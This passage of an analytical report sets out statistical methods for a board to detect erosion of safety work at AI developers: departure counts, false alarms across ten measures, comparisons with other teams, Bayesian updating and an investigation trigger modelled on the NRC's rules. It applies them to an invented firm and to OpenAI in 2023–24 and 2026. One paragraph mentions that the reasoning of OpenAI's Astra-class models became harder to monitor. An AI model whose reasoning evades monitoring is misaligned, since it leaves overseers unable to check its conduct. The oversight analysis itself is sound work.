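The Poisson figures assume that one person's departure has no effect on anyone else's. Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Turnover Contagion*, tested this assumption at 45 branches of a regional bank and in 1,038 departments of a hospitality company. They found that people were more likely to quit if their coworkers were less tied to their jobs or were looking for other work, even after allowing for each person's own ties to the job. Their explanation is that people who are unsure whether to leave look at what their colleagues are doing.

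A bad manager could also make a whole department want to leave, so the study does not prove that quitting is contagious. Either way, the departures would not be independent. In a leadership dispute, everyone on a safety team hears the same bad news in the same week, and a competitor may then try to hire several of them at once.

Suppose that Larkfield's safety staff always leave in pairs, at the same average rate of 15% a year. The chance of losing four or more in six months doubles to 24%, and the chance of losing six or more rises from 1% to 7%. A cluster of departures is therefore more likely than the Poisson model predicts. It still does damage, because losing six people removes a quarter of the team whatever the reason.

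### False alarms among ten measures

Larkfield's board also tracks nine other measures, such as computing power and days of testing. It has set a limit for each that chance alone would cross 5% of the time. If the ten measures are independent, at least one will give a false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and two or more will do so about 9% of the time.

A critic who looks through ten measures after a dispute will often find one that has worsened, and the company can just as easily dismiss a real decline as bad luck. Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) describes how the Arizona Public Service Company blamed isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies when inspectors first saw performance falling at its nuclear plant. Performance then fell further, and the utility eventually replaced its senior managers. Choosing the measures and limits before a crisis makes it harder for either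 side to pick the figures that suit it.

In practice the ten measures would not be independent. A single hiring freeze could leave posts empty, shorten testing and delay safety fixes. With shared causes like this, fewer quarters would have a false alarm, but those that did would tend to have several, which would look like strong confirmation.

### Comparing the change with other teams and developers

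Larkfield's board can learn more by comparing the change in its safety team with changes elsewhere. These figures are also invented:

| Group | Left in the six months before | Left in the six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's safety team (25 people) | 2 (8%) | 4 (16%) | +8 points |
| Larkfield's other technical staff (400) | 30 (7.5%) | 50 (12.5%) | +5 points |
| Safety staff at competitors (100) | 8 (8%) | 10 (10%) | +2 points |

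Departures among safety staff at competitors indicate what would probably have happened at Larkfield without the dispute. Departures from Larkfield's safety team rose by six points more than theirs, which is one or two people. Comparing the team with Larkfield's other technical staff shows whether it suffered more than the rest of the company. That difference is only three points, which is less than one person.

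The rise from 30 to 50 departures among other staff is much less likely to be due to chance than the rise from two to four on the safety team. The dispute most likely drove people out across the company, including a proportionate number from the safety team. That would still be erosion if Larkfield did not replace the safety staff who left, but it would not suggest that executives had singled out safety. The board should also use several years of earlier departures if it has them, because a baseline of two people in six months mostly reflects chance.

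### From 30% to 63%

Suppose that, before seeing any figures, the board thought there was a 30% chance that safety work was eroding and expected erosion to double the rate of departures. Four or more departures would then be about four times as likely with erosion (52%) as without it (12%).

Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the board's initial estimate of 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by four gives 12 to 7, a probability of 12 in 19, or about 63%. If the board had started at 10%, it would have reached about 31%.

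If people leave in pairs, four or more departures are weaker evidence of erosion. They would be only 2.3 times as likely with erosion as without it, and would raise the probability of erosion to about 50%. A fall in the safety team's computing power that was also four times as likely with erosion would raise a probability of 63% to 87%, but only if the two signs did not share a cause such as a company-wide budget cut.

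A probability of 63% justifies an investigation, which would do little harm compared with a dangerous release, but not dismissing an executive, since the suspicion would be wrong more than a third of the time. The initial 30% is a guess, because nobody has counted how often safety work declines after leadership disputes at AI developers. Directors should therefore check whether their decision would change if they started from a different figure.

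### A rule for investigating

A board or auditor could sort its measures into five kinds: staff, computing power, testing time, authority and outside checks. It would open an investigation if measures of two different kinds stayed beyond their limits for two quarters in a row. If only one worsened, the head of safety would explain the change in writing.

With ten measures, two of each kind, this rule would go off by chance about once in 4,000 pairs of quarters if false alarms were independent and lasted one quarter. But false alarms can last longer, for example because a six-month count of departures, updated every quarter, shares half its data with the previous count. If half of all false alarms lasted into a second quarter, the rule would go off by chance about once in 45 pairs, and more often if the false alarms had shared causes.

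The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decades of experience with a rule of this type. The agency grades problems at reactors by colour, with white for low to moderate importance to safety and yellow for substantial importance. From 2000, two white problems in the same area of safety, such as emergency preparedness, led to an inspection of about 200 hours instead of about 40. In *Recommendation to Revise the Definition of Degraded Cornerstone*, Satorius (2015) reported that the agency's staff could find no documented technical basis for the threshold of two, which an expert panel had chosen out of caution.

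By then, 31 plants had received the longer inspection because of two white problems alone. The NRC's staff reviewed ten years of the resulting reports and found that most lacked good evidence of wider weaknesses. They also found that the 21 white findings from 2011 to 2014 had raised the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core by an average of 4.4 in a million each. Two average findings add up to 8.8 in a million, just below the yellow threshold of ten, while three add up to 13.2. Satorius recommended requiring three white problems before the longer inspection, and the NRC's manual now does. After two, the company must look for a common cause.

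Some NRC staff disagreed. They argued that the prospect of a long inspection made companies fix their problems before inspectors arrived, so finding few problems might mean the rule had worked. The objection is sound and would apply to AI developers too, so a low rate of confirmed problems cannot by itself show that a threshold is too strict.

The nuclear industry complained that the old rule encouraged companies to fight white findings aggressively because a second one had such serious consequences. An AI developer might similarly argue that a researcher who left was not really on the safety team. An investigation also takes time from the safety staff it is meant to protect, possibly just before a launch.

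The rule can also miss real erosion if the measures don't cover what is deteriorating, wherever the threshold is set. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, the NRC's ratings put the Davis-Besse reactor among the best when it was badly degraded. The reactor then shut down for more than two years, and the NRC calculated that it had come closer to a meltdown than any other American reactor since Three Mile Island in 1979.

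The rule's greatest drawback is probably the delay, because an AI developer may release several models in two quarters. The NRC responds to a single yellow problem without waiting for three white ones. Similarly, a board could investigate at once if the head of safety left without a permanent successor, the company closed a safety team, or executives overruled a failed safety test. These events are rare enough that the board could tolerate the extra false alarms.

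### OpenAI in 2023–24

OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed, the same number as Larkfield's. The most useful signals existed inside the company long before the public heard of them:

| Signal | Who could see it, and when | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests for chips | The team and research managers, as each refusal came | May 2024 |
| Sutskever's absence from the team | Colleagues, from November 2023 | May 2024, after conflicting reports |
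| Nine days to test GPT-4o | Testers and managers, before its launch in May 2024 | Later in 2024 |
| Departures of researchers working on long-term risks | Colleagues, as they happened | Gradually, with an estimated total in August 2024 |

Suppose computing power and staffing both worsened in every quarter after the dispute. If the board had started counting in January 2024, the rule would have triggered an investigation at the end of June, six weeks after OpenAI closed the team. Counting the last weeks of 2023 as the first bad quarter would have moved that date up to the end of March, seven weeks before the closure. The faster trigger would have worked much better, because the team lost Sutskever in November. But several directors were new and had just been through the dispute, so an outside auditor would have been a better investigator.

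The figure of nine days, which Fortune (2024) attributed to people familiar with the situation, has no baseline, though it sounds alarming. It would count under the rule only if OpenAI had given similar models more time in the past.

The departures are harder to dismiss. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence fell from about 30 to 16. At Larkfield's normal rate, a group of 30 would lose three people over eight months, not 14. Even at twice that rate, the Poisson model gives a less than 1% probability of 14 or more departures. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although the departures were clearly not independent and the closure of the Superalignment team probably prompted some of them.

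The number does not show that the dispute was the cause. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his concerns about OpenAI's culture began before the dispute and that he had already considered leaving, but that the removal of directors focused on safety "sealed the deal". For him, at least, the dispute seems to have hastened a decision that was already likely.

The public figures allow only a crude comparison with the rest of the company. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI grew from about 770 employees at the time of the dispute to 1,700 nearly a year later. By Kokotajlo's numbers, the researchers he counted fell from roughly 4% of the staff to 1%. This large drop does not show whether they left at a higher rate than their colleagues, because OpenAI could have lost hundreds of engineers and salespeople in the same months and hired even more.

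### OpenAI in 2026

In 2026 the public learned of the main changes within days or weeks. On 10 July WIRED reported Heidecke's departure and the merger of safety and research, and on 8 October the dismissed researchers published their letter. One reason may be that OpenAI had stopped enforcing most of the agreements that kept former employees quiet.

The two-quarter rule still could not have triggered an investigation before the end of December, because the merger happened in the third quarter. The faster trigger would have applied in July, when Heidecke left and OpenAI named only an interim successor. According to Stan, Heidecke had replaced Lilian Weng in 2024, so the interim successor was the third person in the job in about two years.

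By October the board also had a direct warning. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the directors' Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew which conduct the company allowed. OpenAI described the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. A committee following the rule could have commissioned a confidential staff survey that month without first deciding who was right, and compared the answers with any earlier ones OpenAI had.

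According to the letter, part of Korbak's job had been to find out why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. This decline in a safeguard is a further signal, but changes in how OpenAI trained the models could explain it without any change in leadership or resources. It would therefore be a reason to investigate rather than evidence about the merger.

Other signs were more encouraging, including OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and METR's growing access. Investigators should weigh this good news in their conclusions but should still investigate, since a company can give outsiders more access while its own safety staff lose authority.

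For both periods, most of the missing data are simple counts of the people who worked on safety at the start of each quarter, those who joined, left or changed teams, and those who left comparable research and product teams. Without these counts, outsiders cannot estimate how many departures to expect in a normal half-year at OpenAI.
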